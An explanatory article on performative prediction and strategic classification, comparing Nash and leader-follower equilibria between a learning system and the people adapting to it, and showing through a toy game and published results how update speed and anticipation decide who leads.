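# Update speed and who leads when a learning system and its users adapt to each other

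## What does it mean for a model or its users to lead?

A model that makes predictions about people can change how they behave, and the organisation behind the model will eventually retrain it on the changed behaviour. For example, some loan applicants work out that extra credit cards raise the score a bank's model gives them, so they sign up for several. The bank then trains its next model on data that includes those extra cards. Researchers in machine learning and game theory study where this mutual adjustment settles, which depends on how fast each side adjusts and whether either side anticipates what the other will do. Here, the *learner* is the model together with the organisation that trains and updates it. The *population* is the people whose behaviour the model learns from and who adjust to it.

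*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. The email provider retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week and judge the result by that week's clicks. A spammer who writes the email most likely to get past Monday morning's filter will get fewer clicks than expected, because the provider will have retrained on that email by Monday afternoon, and nearly all of the week's clicks depend on the retrained filter. The spammer should instead work out which email will still get through after the filter has adjusted to it.

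If the speeds are swapped, the provider leaves one filter in place for months while spammers rewrite their emails every week. A spammer can treat this filter as fixed and look for the email that best gets past it. The provider now has to think ahead, because for most of the time it is in use, the filter will receive emails that spammers wrote with it in mind.

Game theorists call the side that chooses first, knowing that the other will react, the *leader*, and the side that reacts the *follower*. The spammers can lead against the fast filter, and the provider can lead with the slow one. The slow side can lead because its choice stands long enough for the quick side to settle on a response. This differs from ordinary speech, where the quicker party is the one in the lead.

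All of this assumes that the slow side thinks ahead. A side is *anticipating* if it takes the other's reaction into account when it chooses, and *myopic* if it treats the other's present behaviour as fixed. Spammers who rewrite their messages once a week but study only that morning's filter are slow and myopic, so they make no use of being the slower side.

### Best responses and equilibria

Zrnic and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters, which the learner picks, and μ for the population's combined behaviour. In the spam example, μ might record the length and wording of the emails. The learner tries to minimize a loss L(μ, θ), and the population tries to minimize a cost R(μ, θ).

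A *best response* is the action that is best for one side when the other side's action is held fixed. Write m(θ) for the population's best response to a model and t(μ) for the learner's best response to a pattern of behaviour:

m(θ) = the μ that minimises R(μ, θ)

t(μ) = the θ that minimises L(μ, θ)

For simplicity, suppose each of these is unique. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so μ = m(θ) and θ = t(μ). Neither side can gain by changing only its own action.

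A *Stackelberg equilibrium*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the outcome when a leader chooses knowing that the follower will best respond. There are two of them here, one for each possible leader:

Learner-led: θ minimises L(m(θ), θ), and the population answers with m(θ)

Population-led: μ minimises R(μ, t(μ)), and the learner answers with t(μ)

The learner holds μ fixed when it minimises L(μ, θ) over θ, but when it minimises L(m(θ), θ), μ changes with each candidate θ.

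A leader never does worse than it would at a Nash equilibrium, because it can always choose its Nash action, and the follower's best response to that is the follower's own Nash action. The follower may do better or worse than it would at that equilibrium.

### The same ideas in machine learning

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, formalized the learner-led game for a learner that accepts some people and rejects others. In their opening example, a school admissions model might well use the number of books in a household, because it correlates with how well a child does at school. But books are cheap, so parents who hear about the rule can buy many of them to improve their child's chances of admission.

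In the formal version, a player named Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each person +1 or −1. A player named Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejected (−1) to accepted (+1) is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant moves to the lowest-cost accepted point if the move costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Jury labels people after they have moved, but wants the labels to be correct for their *original* features. *Strategic classification* is the problem of classifying people who change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers did only a little gaming. They had to estimate the cost of each change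 to a spammer themselves, but they also tested what happened when the estimate was wrong.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that people try to game the model. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying the model changes, for whatever reason, the data the model will be used on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely without anyone acting strategically.

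Their main device is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once the learner deploys the model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a single data point z, then

Risk(θ, D(θ′)) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ′)

is the loss of one model on the data that another model brings about. There are now two different things that one might mean by a good model. Write θₛ for a *performatively stable* point and θₒ for a *performatively optimal* one:

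θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest possible loss after the population has reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, liken stable models to echo chambers because the incoming data give no reason to change the model, even though a better one may exist. They also point out that a learner can check for stability with the data it already has, by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. It cannot check for optimality this way, because current data do not in general show how other models would perform once deployed.

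In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + cX + sθX, where c is the coin's built-in bias and s is how strongly the model's score affects the outcome. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model is θ = c/(1 − s), and the optimal one is θ = c/(1 − 2s).

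Suppose c and s are both 0.2. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When X is +1, it predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is the true chance. The optimal model has θ = 0.333. It predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated scores make the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Stable and optimal points rarely coincide exactly, but they can be close. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied a forecaster whose stated probabilities influence the event and who is scored by a rule that normally rewards honesty. They proved that if the function describing this influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no forecast short of certainty is both optimal and self-confirming.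 Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss function is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that without such conditions a stable model can be far from optimal, so they develop methods that aim at the optimum directly.

### Why stable means Nash and optimal means learner-led

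Nothing in the definition of D(θ) requires a second player. But suppose there is one, and that the data come from a population that best responds to the model. Perdomo and colleagues spell out the recipe for strategic classification: draw a person from the original population, let that person change their features in whatever way pays best against θ, and record the result. In the notation above, the data that follow the deployment of θ are the data of a population behaving as m(θ), and so

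Risk(θ′, D(θ)) = L(m(θ), θ′).

A stable θₛ minimises L(m(θₛ), θ) over θ, with the population's behaviour μₛ = m(θₛ) held fixed. So θₛ is the learner's best response to μₛ. By this equation, μₛ is also the population's best response to θₛ, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. The same argument in reverse shows that any Nash equilibrium gives a stable point. An optimal θₒ minimises L(m(θ), θ), where the population's behaviour changes with θ. By the same equation, this is the definition of a learner-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

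Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state both parts of this match and use the Nash part to prove a hardness result. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly the loss gradient shifts when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if this ratio is allowed to exceed 1 even slightly, finding an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a task for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

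The match depends on the assumption that people best respond, and there are reasons to be careful with it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) considers a learner that accepts everyone above a cutoff. If everybody best responds, nobody stays just below the cutoff, because anyone that close gains by moving above it. Credit scores from 2003 show no such gap below 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans at the time.

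Worse, a few people who never change their features are enough to upset the equilibrium. Suppose the cutoff is high because most applicants inflate their features. The few who don't are then the only applicants just below it, and many of them deserve to pass. Retraining lowers the cutoff to let them in, the strategic majority adjusts to the new cutoff, and the next retraining raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in this setting no stable point exists if any share of the population, however small, is non-strategic. Retraining then alternates between two cutoffs forever. They attribute this to the abrupt jump between rejection and acceptance, and show that stable points return, at least in a local sense, if the population's overall response is smooth.

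### A small game

The following game has a smooth response and can be solved by hand. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers measure nothing real. Users of an AI assistant ask for a certain kind of reply, say reassurance, at level μ. The assistant supplies it at level θ. The population's cost and the learner's loss are

R(μ, θ) = ½μ² − bμ − κμθ

L(μ, θ) = ½(θ − μ)² + aμ

with b = 1, κ = 0.25 and a = 0.3.

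Users get a benefit b from each unit they ask for, and a further benefit κθ that grows with how much the assistant supplies. The term ½μ² subtracts the time and effort of asking, which grow faster than demand. The squared gap penalizes the learner when supply differs from demand. The learner also bears a burden of 0.3 for each unit of demand, perhaps from complaints or damage to its reputation. Matching demand more closely doesn't reduce this burden, which falls only if users ask for less.

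Setting the slope of R with respect to μ to zero gives the population's best response, m(θ) = 1 + 0.25θ, so each extra unit of supply raises demand by a quarter of a unit. Setting the slope of L with respect to θ to zero gives the learner's best response, t(μ) = μ, which matches what users ask for.

At the Nash equilibrium both conditions hold, so μ = 1 + 0.25μ, which gives μ = θ = 1.333. Repeated retraining converges to this point quickly. If the assistant starts at θ = 0 and users respond fully after each update, successive retrained models have θ = 1, 1.25, 1.313 and 1.328, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

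If the learner leads, it puts m(θ) in place of μ in its own loss and minimises

½(0.75θ − 1)² + 0.3(1 + 0.25θ).

The slope is 0.75(0.75θ − 1) + 0.075, which is zero at θ = 1.2. Users answer with μ = 1.3.

If the population leads, it puts t(μ) = μ in place of θ and minimises 0.25μ² − μ. The minimum is at μ = 2, and the learner follows to θ = 2.

| Outcome | Supply θ | Demand μ | Learner's loss L | Population's cost R |
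|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.400 | −0.889 |
| Learner-led | 1.200 | 1.300 | 0.395 | −0.845 |
| Population-led | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.600 | −1.000 |

Lower numbers are better for both sides. The two right-hand columns don't share a unit, so their numbers are comparable within a column but not across a row.

The learner gains by leading because it can lower demand by deliberately supplying a little less than users ask for. At the Nash equilibrium the fit is perfect, and the penalty for misfit grows with the square of the gap, so a slight cut in supply does the learner almost no harm. The cut also lowers demand, and each unit by which demand falls saves the learner 0.3. The misfit penalty is 0.005, while the fall in demand from 1.333 to 1.3 saves 0.010, leaving the learner 0.005 better off. A myopic learner would never make this cut, because it takes demand as given,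 and if demand is fixed, any gap only adds to the penalty.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two effects *learning* and *steering*. Learning means doing well on the current data, and steering means moving the data to where a low loss is easier to achieve. If demand stayed as it is at the Nash equilibrium, a supply of 1.2 would raise the loss from 0.400 to 0.409. But demand shifts in response, which lowers the loss by 0.014, so the learner gains more from steering than it gives up in learning.

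The population gains by leading for a similar reason, but its follower responds much more strongly. If users ask for one more unit, the assistant supplies one more unit. At the Nash equilibrium, asking for slightly more than they otherwise would does users almost no harm, and they benefit from the extra supply. They raise their request until the harm from asking for any more would outweigh the benefit, which happens at μ = 2. If users took the supply of 2 as fixed, they would ask for only 1.5. They ask for 2 because they know that asking for 1.5 would soon bring supply down to 1.5 as well.

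Leading therefore gives an advantage only if the follower reacts and that reaction matters to the leader. With κ = 0, users neither respond to the assistant's supply nor benefit from it, and all three outcomes are μ = θ = 1. With a = 0, the learner's objective does not favor any level of demand, so its best move as leader is the Nash action, though the population would still gain by leading.

In this game each side would rather lead than follow, and whichever leads gains at the other's expense. This isn't true in general, since Zrnic and colleagues prove that in some standard learning problems both sides do at least as well, and sometimes better, when the population leads.

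*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), defines stability and optimality in the usual way, but an appendix describes the leader's solution as a Nash equilibrium and pairs Nash with performative *optimality*. The learner-led row of the table shows that this cannot be right. Users ask for 1.3 and the assistant supplies 1.2. If users stayed at 1.3, the learner could cut its loss from 0.395 to 0.390 by moving to 1.3, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. A related claim is true and may be what was intended. If the follower's strategy is a complete plan, with an answer to every θ the leader might choose, then the leader's choice and that plan form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the leader moves first. The two resulting actions generally do not form one in the game defined by L and R alone.

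### How the learner came to be the only leader

Performative prediction has names for the Nash and learner-led rows of the table, but not for the population-led row. Its distribution map, D(θ), makes the data an immediate function of the model, so it cannot represent a population that settles on some behaviour and waits for the learner to adapt to it.

Most work on strategic classification also assumes that the learner moves first. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, observe that the relevant equilibrium depends on who reveals information first, and conclude that the learner should aim for the Stackelberg equilibrium in which people respond to its classifier. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, reports that in the vast majority of papers, people best respond to the learner's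 rule. The learner usually announces that rule in advance, which gives it what game theorists call commitment power.

Zrnic and colleagues trace the habit of treating the learner as the leader to an assumption about time that earlier authors seldom stated. Most of this work assumes that the data reflect the population's best response as soon as the learner updates its model. Because people respond at once, they are always faster than the learner, so the learner always leads. This assumption fails when spammers need a week to rewrite their emails, or when a provider retrains its model every couple of hours.

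## Is a difference in speed enough to decide who leads?

A difference in speed is not enough to decide who leads. The slower side can lead, but only if it takes the other side's reaction into account when it chooses. If both sides are myopic, they settle at the Nash equilibrium however much faster one of them is. We can show this with the small game from the previous section, in which users ask an assistant for reassurance at level μ and the assistant supplies it at level θ.

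### Two myopic sides at any speed

Suppose that each side follows *gradient descent*. At every moment it shifts its own action in the direction that lowers its own cost, moving faster where the slope is steeper, and it treats the other side's action as fixed. The slope of the users' cost R with respect to μ is μ − 1 − 0.25θ, and the slope of the learner's loss L with respect to θ is θ − μ. If p is the population's speed and q the learner's, then

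dμ/dt = −p(μ − 1 − 0.25θ)

dθ/dt = −q(θ − μ)

Movement stops when both brackets are zero, which happens only at the Nash equilibrium, μ = θ = 1.333. The speeds p and q multiply the brackets, so they affect how quickly the two sides get there and by what route, but they can't change where the brackets are zero.

The result holds even if the learner is so fast that θ always equals μ. Putting μ in place of θ in the first equation gives

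dμ/dt = −p(0.75μ − 1),

which is still zero at 1.333. This may seem odd, because these users would be better off asking for 2. But they work out their slope as if supply would stay where it is, and at 1.333 that slope is zero, so they never discover that the assistant would follow.

Repeated retraining, in which the learner refits its model completely at intervals instead of adjusting it continuously, has the same resting point. Suppose that between retrainings, users close a share s of the gap between what they ask for and their best response. Each round then multiplies the distance from 1.333 by 1 − 0.75s. If the learner waits until users have responded fully (s = 1), the distance falls below 1% of its starting value in four rounds. If it retrains after they have closed only a tenth of the gap, this takes 60 rounds. Both learners end at 1.333. A learner that waits longer gets data that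 reflect its current model more fully, but it still fits the next model as if those data would stay the same.

### What the slow side has to add

The slope that a myopic side uses is a *partial derivative*: the change in its cost per unit of its own action, with the other side's action held fixed. A leader needs the *total derivative*, which adds the effect that comes through the other side's reaction. For a population that leads, it is

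(μ − 1 − 0.25θ) + (−0.25μ) × 1.

The first bracket is the partial derivative from before. The second part is the product of −0.25μ, the change in the users' cost per unit of extra supply, and 1, the extra supply that each unit of demand brings. At the Nash equilibrium the first bracket is zero and the second part is −0.333, so users can still lower their cost by asking for more. If the learner is fast enough to keep θ equal to μ, the total is 0.5μ − 1, which is zero at μ = 2, the population-led outcome.

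For a learner that leads, the total derivative is

(θ − μ) + (μ − θ + 0.3) × 0.25.

At the Nash equilibrium this equals 0.075, so the learner can lower its loss by supplying less. If the population is fast enough to keep μ at its best response, 1 + 0.25θ, the total is zero at θ = 1.2, which is the learner-led outcome.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) turned this into a general learning rule in which the leader descends the total derivative of its cost and the follower descends the partial derivative of its own. To calculate the follower's reaction, the leader takes how much its action shifts the slope of the follower's cost, divides that by how sharply the follower's cost curves, and reverses the sign. In the running game, this gives −(−1)/1 = 1 for the learner's reaction and −(−0.25)/1 = 0.25 for the population's.

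Users of an AI assistant don't know its loss function, so they can't do this calculation, but they can experiment. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a person who does this. The simulated person tries two nearby actions, lets the AI update several times in response to each, and moves towards the action with the lower resulting cost. The person doesn't need to know what the AI is trying to achieve, but must give it time to react before comparing the costs.

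The same procedure works in the running game. Suppose that each of the learner's updates closes a tenth of the gap between supply and demand. The point where users settle then depends on how many updates the learner makes before they compare:

| Learner's updates before users compare costs | Share of the reaction that has arrived | Where demand settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.333 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.379 |
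| 10 | 65% | 1.703 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.995 |

Here speed does change the outcome, because it determines how much of the learner's reaction is included in the costs users observe. The outcomes in between are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria. Fiez and colleagues similarly point out that LOLA, an earlier method in which a player accounts only for its opponent's next learning step, need not end at either kind of equilibrium.

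This helps to explain a result in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023). They found that when a machine adapted faster, the people playing against it moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. They point out that if the people had also been following plain gradient descent, a change of speed would not have changed where play settled. People who judge an action by the cost they see after the machine has reacted are doing something closer to the experiment in the table.

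### What speed contributes

The total derivative assumes that the other side responds fully. Fiez and colleagues require the leader to be slower because this assumption is nearly true at every step if the follower makes many updates for each of the leader's.

Suppose users at the Nash equilibrium jump to μ = 2. Supply is still 1.333, so their cost at first rises from −0.889 to −0.667. It then falls as the learner catches up, but stays above its original level until supply reaches 1.778, two thirds of the way to 2. If the learner retrains every few hours and users reconsider their habits once a month, users are worse off only very briefly. If the learner retrains once a year, users who reconsider every month will see only that asking for more has made things worse, and most will probably go back to asking for less.

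The following table combines speed with anticipation. It assumes that an anticipating side counts whatever reaction arrives before its own next move.

| Who anticipates | Slow population, fast learner | Slow learner, fast population |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nash: μ = θ = 1.333 | Nash: μ = θ = 1.333 |
| Population only | Population-led: μ = θ = 2 | Nash: μ = θ = 1.333 |
| Learner only | Nash: μ = θ = 1.333 | Learner-led: θ = 1.2, μ = 1.3 |
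| Both | Population-led: μ = θ = 2 | Learner-led: θ = 1.2, μ = 1.3 |

In this table, the fast side gains nothing by anticipating the slow side's reaction. The slow side barely changes before the fast side moves again, so there is almost no reaction to anticipate, and the fast side behaves like a myopic one. The slow side therefore leads when both sides anticipate. The table leaves out the case where the fast side looks beyond its own next move and accepts a temporary loss.

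### The theory of two timescales

The equations so far leave out noise. A real learner estimates its slope from a sample of users, so the estimate varies a little from sample to sample. *Stochastic approximation* is the theory of processes that keep correcting an estimate using noisy measurements, in ever smaller steps. The steps have to shrink quickly enough for the noise to average out, but slowly enough that the estimate can move as far as it needs to. Formally, the steps must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy both conditions.

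In the two-timescale version, both sides update in every round, but the slow side's steps shrink faster, so the ratio of its step to the fast side's tends to zero. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the fast side's step in round k is 1/(1 + k) and the slow side's is 1/(1 + k log(k + 1)). The slow side's step is about a seventh of the fast side's after a thousand rounds and about a fourteenth after a million.

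The analysis then has two stages. The first treats the slow side's action as constant, because it barely changes. The fast side then has an ordinary minimization problem, and it converges to its best response as long as that problem has a single solution that it can reach from any starting point. The second stage replaces the fast side's action with that best response and follows the slow side alone.

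The result after the second stage depends on which derivative the slow side uses. In the 2019 paper by Chasnov and colleagues, both sides use partial derivatives. They proved that the slow side's path then approaches the path of a player who descends its partial derivative while the other side is always at its best response. In the running game, with a slow population, this is the equation dμ/dt = −p(0.75μ − 1), which leads to 1.333. Fiez and colleagues apply the same theory to a slow side that uses its total derivative, which gives dμ/dt = −p(0.5μ − 1) and leads to 2. The separation of timescales is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the results differ.

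The second result doesn't always hold outside simple games. Fiez and colleagues note that when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, their process may cycle forever or settle at a point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium. Neither can happen in the running game, because its equations are linear and have a single resting point that attracts every path.

Chasnov and colleagues nevertheless suggest that it is best to be the slower learner, and they compare the slower player to a Stackelberg leader. In one of their example games, two players each choose a position on a circle, and each wants to be close to a favorite spot and far from the other player. The game has two stable Nash equilibria. When one player learned ten times as fast as the other, the pair could reach a different equilibrium than they did at equal speeds, even from the same starting position.

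So if there are several Nash equilibria, speed can determine which one the players reach. This is not the same as leading, and a difference in speed doesn't always help the slower player. The cost functions imply that both players do better at the equilibrium that the highlighted paths reached at equal speeds. Their costs are −0.97 and −1.70 there, compared with −0.32 and −1.29 at the other equilibrium (lower is better).

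### Speed and stability

Speed can also affect whether a resting point is *stable*, meaning that the two sides return to it after a small disturbance. A change in relative speed can sometimes make a stable point unstable, or an unstable point stable, without moving it.

If each side chooses a single number, as in the running game, this can't happen to a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary kind, where each side's cost curves upwards in its own action. Let A and D be the curvatures of the two sides' costs in their own actions, and let B and C measure how much each side's action shifts the other's slope. The resting point is stable if

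pA + qD > 0 and pq(AD − BC) > 0.

Since A and D are both positive, the first condition holds at any speeds. The second requires only that AD − BC be positive, which the speeds don't affect. In the running game AD − BC is 0.75, so the Nash equilibrium is stable for every p and q. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, proved more generally that when each player's action is a single number, a point that is both stable and a Nash equilibrium remains stable when the learning rates change.

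When each side adjusts several numbers, there is no such guarantee. A real model has billions of parameters, and Chasnov and colleagues report that a stable Nash equilibrium can become unstable when one side decides to learn more slowly. A company that retrained its model less often in the hope of leading might therefore stop the process from settling. In a companion paper on actions with several components, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) showed that Nash equilibria are stable at any ratio of speeds in *zero-sum* games, where whatever one side gains the other loses.

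Stackelberg equilibria of zero-sum games are more sensitive. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give an example that splits into two independent games, one of which can be written as

f(x, y) = −½x² − xy − ¼y².

The first player chooses x to make f small, and the second chooses y to make f large. The only resting point is x = y = 0. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0, f is −½x², and the first player can lower it by moving x away from 0. But it is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the first player as leader. The second player's best response to any x is y = −2x, which makes f equal to ½x², so a first player who anticipates that response does best by choosing x = 0.

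When both players follow their partial derivatives at equal speeds, they move away from this point. If the second player is more than twice as fast, they return to it, because the second player responds soon enough to push the first player back. Fiez and Ratliff proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, a resting point of a zero-sum game is stable at all sufficiently large speed ratios exactly when it is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player leading.

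### Why zero-sum games are different

The slow player in that example reached the leader's outcome despite being myopic because the game was zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the partial and total derivatives agree once the follower has responded. At the follower's best response, a small change in the follower's action makes no difference to the follower's cost, or to the leader's, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The reaction term in the total derivative is therefore zero, so a myopic leader facing a very fast follower already uses the right slope.

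In the running game the reaction term is not zero, because when supply matches demand, a little extra supply barely hurts the learner but still benefits the users. Much of the work on timescales is about zero-sum games, partly because of interest in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. It would be a mistake to infer from that work that slowness is enough to make a side the leader in the running game.

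It doesn't matter who leads if a zero-sum game is also *convex-concave*, meaning that f curves upwards or is straight in the action of the player who wants it small, and curves downwards or is straight in the action of the player who wants it large. Under mild conditions on the available actions, such a game has a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*). If the first player, who wants f small, leads with some other action x, the second player can reply with y*. Since x* is a best response to y*, f(x, y*) can't be lower than f(x*, y*), and the second player's best reply to x is at least as bad for the leader as y*. The leader therefore can't do better than the Nash value, and gets exactly that value by choosing x*. The same argument applies if the second player leads.

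The game f above fails this test because it curves downwards in x, and the running game fails because it is not zero-sum. Users and learner both benefit when supply and demand rise and fall together, so each can gain by influencing the other.

### Leaders and followers in preference training

Several recent methods for training language models on human preferences also use a leader and a follower with different speeds. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the prompt and the answer and tries to write a better one. A model of human preferences compares the two answers. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. The follower takes larger training steps than the leader. Of the step ratios tested (1, 5 and 10), 5 gave the best results, and the preference model then favored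 the follower's answer over the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a similar arrangement to find mistakes in preference models. The follower looks for a second answer that makes a group of preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader looks for a first answer that makes this hard to do. They proved that training with a simplified version of the algorithm converges to the unique Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader's steps are smaller than the follower's after each is scaled by how strongly the method holds that player to its starting behavior.

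In both methods, when the leader updates, it treats the follower's current behavior as fixed. This works because the two players have exactly opposed objectives, so a fast follower is enough to make the leader's partial derivative nearly right. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) also separates the update speeds, but does so to let the fast follower track a statistical bias in the training estimates.

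The leader and follower in these methods are both parts of one training process, and its designers set both speeds. If people take part, they supply preference data beforehand and don't adjust to the model while it trains. People who use a finished assistant change at their own pace and have their own interests, which are rarely the exact opposite of the learner's.

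## What has been proved for strategic classification, and who gains from leading?

Zrnic and colleagues proved that a learner can reach either Stackelberg equilibrium by choosing how often it updates. The two sides settle at the learner-led outcome if the learner updates more slowly than the population, and at the population-led one if it updates faster. These theorems assume that the slower side anticipates the other's response, unlike the previous section, where both sides were myopic and ended at the Nash equilibrium at any speed.

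### Epochs and regret

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into *epochs*. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates τ times. A learner that updates more slowly than the population is *proactive*, and one that updates faster is *reactive*.

The population updates at a fixed speed, and the learner chooses its own. Zrnic and colleagues think this assumption fits large online platforms, which can retrain whenever they like and already monitor how quickly their data drift.

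Neither side knows the other's loss function, so both have to learn from experience. Zrnic and colleagues avoid specifying how the population does this. They assume only that it is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. This takes a different form in each case:

- If the learner is proactive, the model θ stays in place for the whole epoch. The population's average R(μ, θ) over its τ updates must approach the lowest value of R(μ, θ) for that θ.
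- If the learner is reactive, it answers each μ with some reaction t(μ). The population's average R(μ, t(μ)) over many epochs must approach the lowest value of R(μ, t(μ)).

The first condition requires only that people learn to respond to a fixed model. The second is stricter because it compares what the population did with what it could have done *given how the learner would have reacted*.

In the running game, users at the Nash equilibrium have no regret in the ordinary sense, because asking for 1.333 is the best response to a supply of 1.333. They do have regret by the second condition, because if they had always asked for 2, the learner would have followed and their cost would have been −1 instead of −0.889. Users who ask for 2 satisfy the second condition but have regret in the ordinary sense, because with supply fixed at 2 they could lower their cost to −1.125 by asking for 1.5.

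So the second condition rules out myopic users by assumption. Zrnic and colleagues argue that when the learner is fast, behaving rationally means meeting this condition. They point out that people can meet it by trial and error if losses vary smoothly with behavior, and they cite reports of ride-hailing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares.

### A slow learner that leads

For the proactive case, Zrnic and colleagues give the learner a method that needs only the value of its loss. The leader in the method of Fiez and colleagues has to calculate how the follower will react, but this learner finds out by waiting. It keeps a working model φ, and in each epoch it

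1. picks a random direction u and deploys the slightly altered model φ + δu,
2. waits while the population makes its τ updates, and measures the loss L,
3. replaces φ with φ − η(d/δ)Lu, where d is the number of parameters and η is the step size.

A single step of this kind is mostly noise. If losses are positive, the learner always moves away from the direction it has just tried, even if that direction was good. But it moves further after a high loss than after a low one, so averaged over random directions, its steps follow the slope of a slightly smoothed version of L(m(θ), θ), the function a leader should minimize.

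The running game has only two directions, up and down. Suppose the learner is at the Nash equilibrium and δ is 0.1. Its loss is 0.410 if it supplies 1.433 and waits, and 0.395 if it supplies 1.233 and waits. Dividing the difference of 0.015 by the distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 0.075. This is the total derivative from the previous section, which the learner has found without any information about the users' costs.

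The theorem requires L(m(θ), θ) to be convex. As τ grows, the learner's total regret over T epochs, measured against the learner-led outcome, is at most of order √d·T^(3/4). The proof adds up three errors. Smoothing causes an error that grows with δ, the random steps cause noise that grows as δ shrinks, and the population's incomplete response causes an error that disappears as epochs get longer. Choosing δ and η to balance the first two gives the rate.

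Average regret per epoch therefore falls like √d/T^(1/4), so the learner needs 16 times as many epochs to halve it. Constants aside, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds d², which is about a hundred epochs for a credit score with ten parameters and a trillion for a model with a million parameters. Zrnic and colleagues note that a learner can sometimes do better by first estimating how the population responds.

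A second theorem is meant to show that epochs of a fixed, finite length are enough. It assumes that the population follows gradient descent and that its cost satisfies a curvature condition,

γ(R − lowest R) ≤ ½ × (slope of R)²,

which ensures that the slope is steep wherever the cost is far from its minimum. Each epoch starts where the last one ended, so people don't have to begin their adjustment again. Their distance from the best response shrinks by a constant factor in each epoch, while the learner's steps, which reopen the gap, get smaller and smaller. Zrnic and colleagues conclude that the total lag grows only like √T and that the regret rate is unchanged. If people began each epoch from an arbitrary point, the lag would add a constant amount of regret per epoch.

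The running game is a counterexample to this second theorem. The learner's steps shrink, but it also draws a new random alteration δu in every epoch, and the population has only τ updates to react to it. The learner can detect its own influence only through that reaction. If only a tenth of the reaction has happened when the learner measures its loss, the learner accounts for only a tenth of its influence, however many epochs it runs.

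The running game meets the theorem's conditions for any epoch length. But if each of the users' updates closes a tenth of the gap to their best response, the learner settles at a supply of 1.323 with one update per epoch, 1.256 with ten and 1.201 with fifty, while the learner-led outcome is 1.2. The published proof omits the change in δu from one epoch to the next and a factor of d/δ in the loss due to the lag. The result for ever longer epochs still holds after both corrections. Fifty updates per epoch bring the learner within 0.001 of the learner-led outcome here, so a moderate fixed length may well be good enough in practice.

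### A slow population that leads

A reactive learner can use ordinary gradient descent, treating the population's behavior as fixed, as long as it gets close to its best response before the epoch ends. Zrnic and colleagues first show that, with such a learner, the population's total loss approaches the sum of R(μ, t(μ)) over the actions μ it has taken as τ grows. The population is therefore in the leader's position even if it doesn't choose its actions well.

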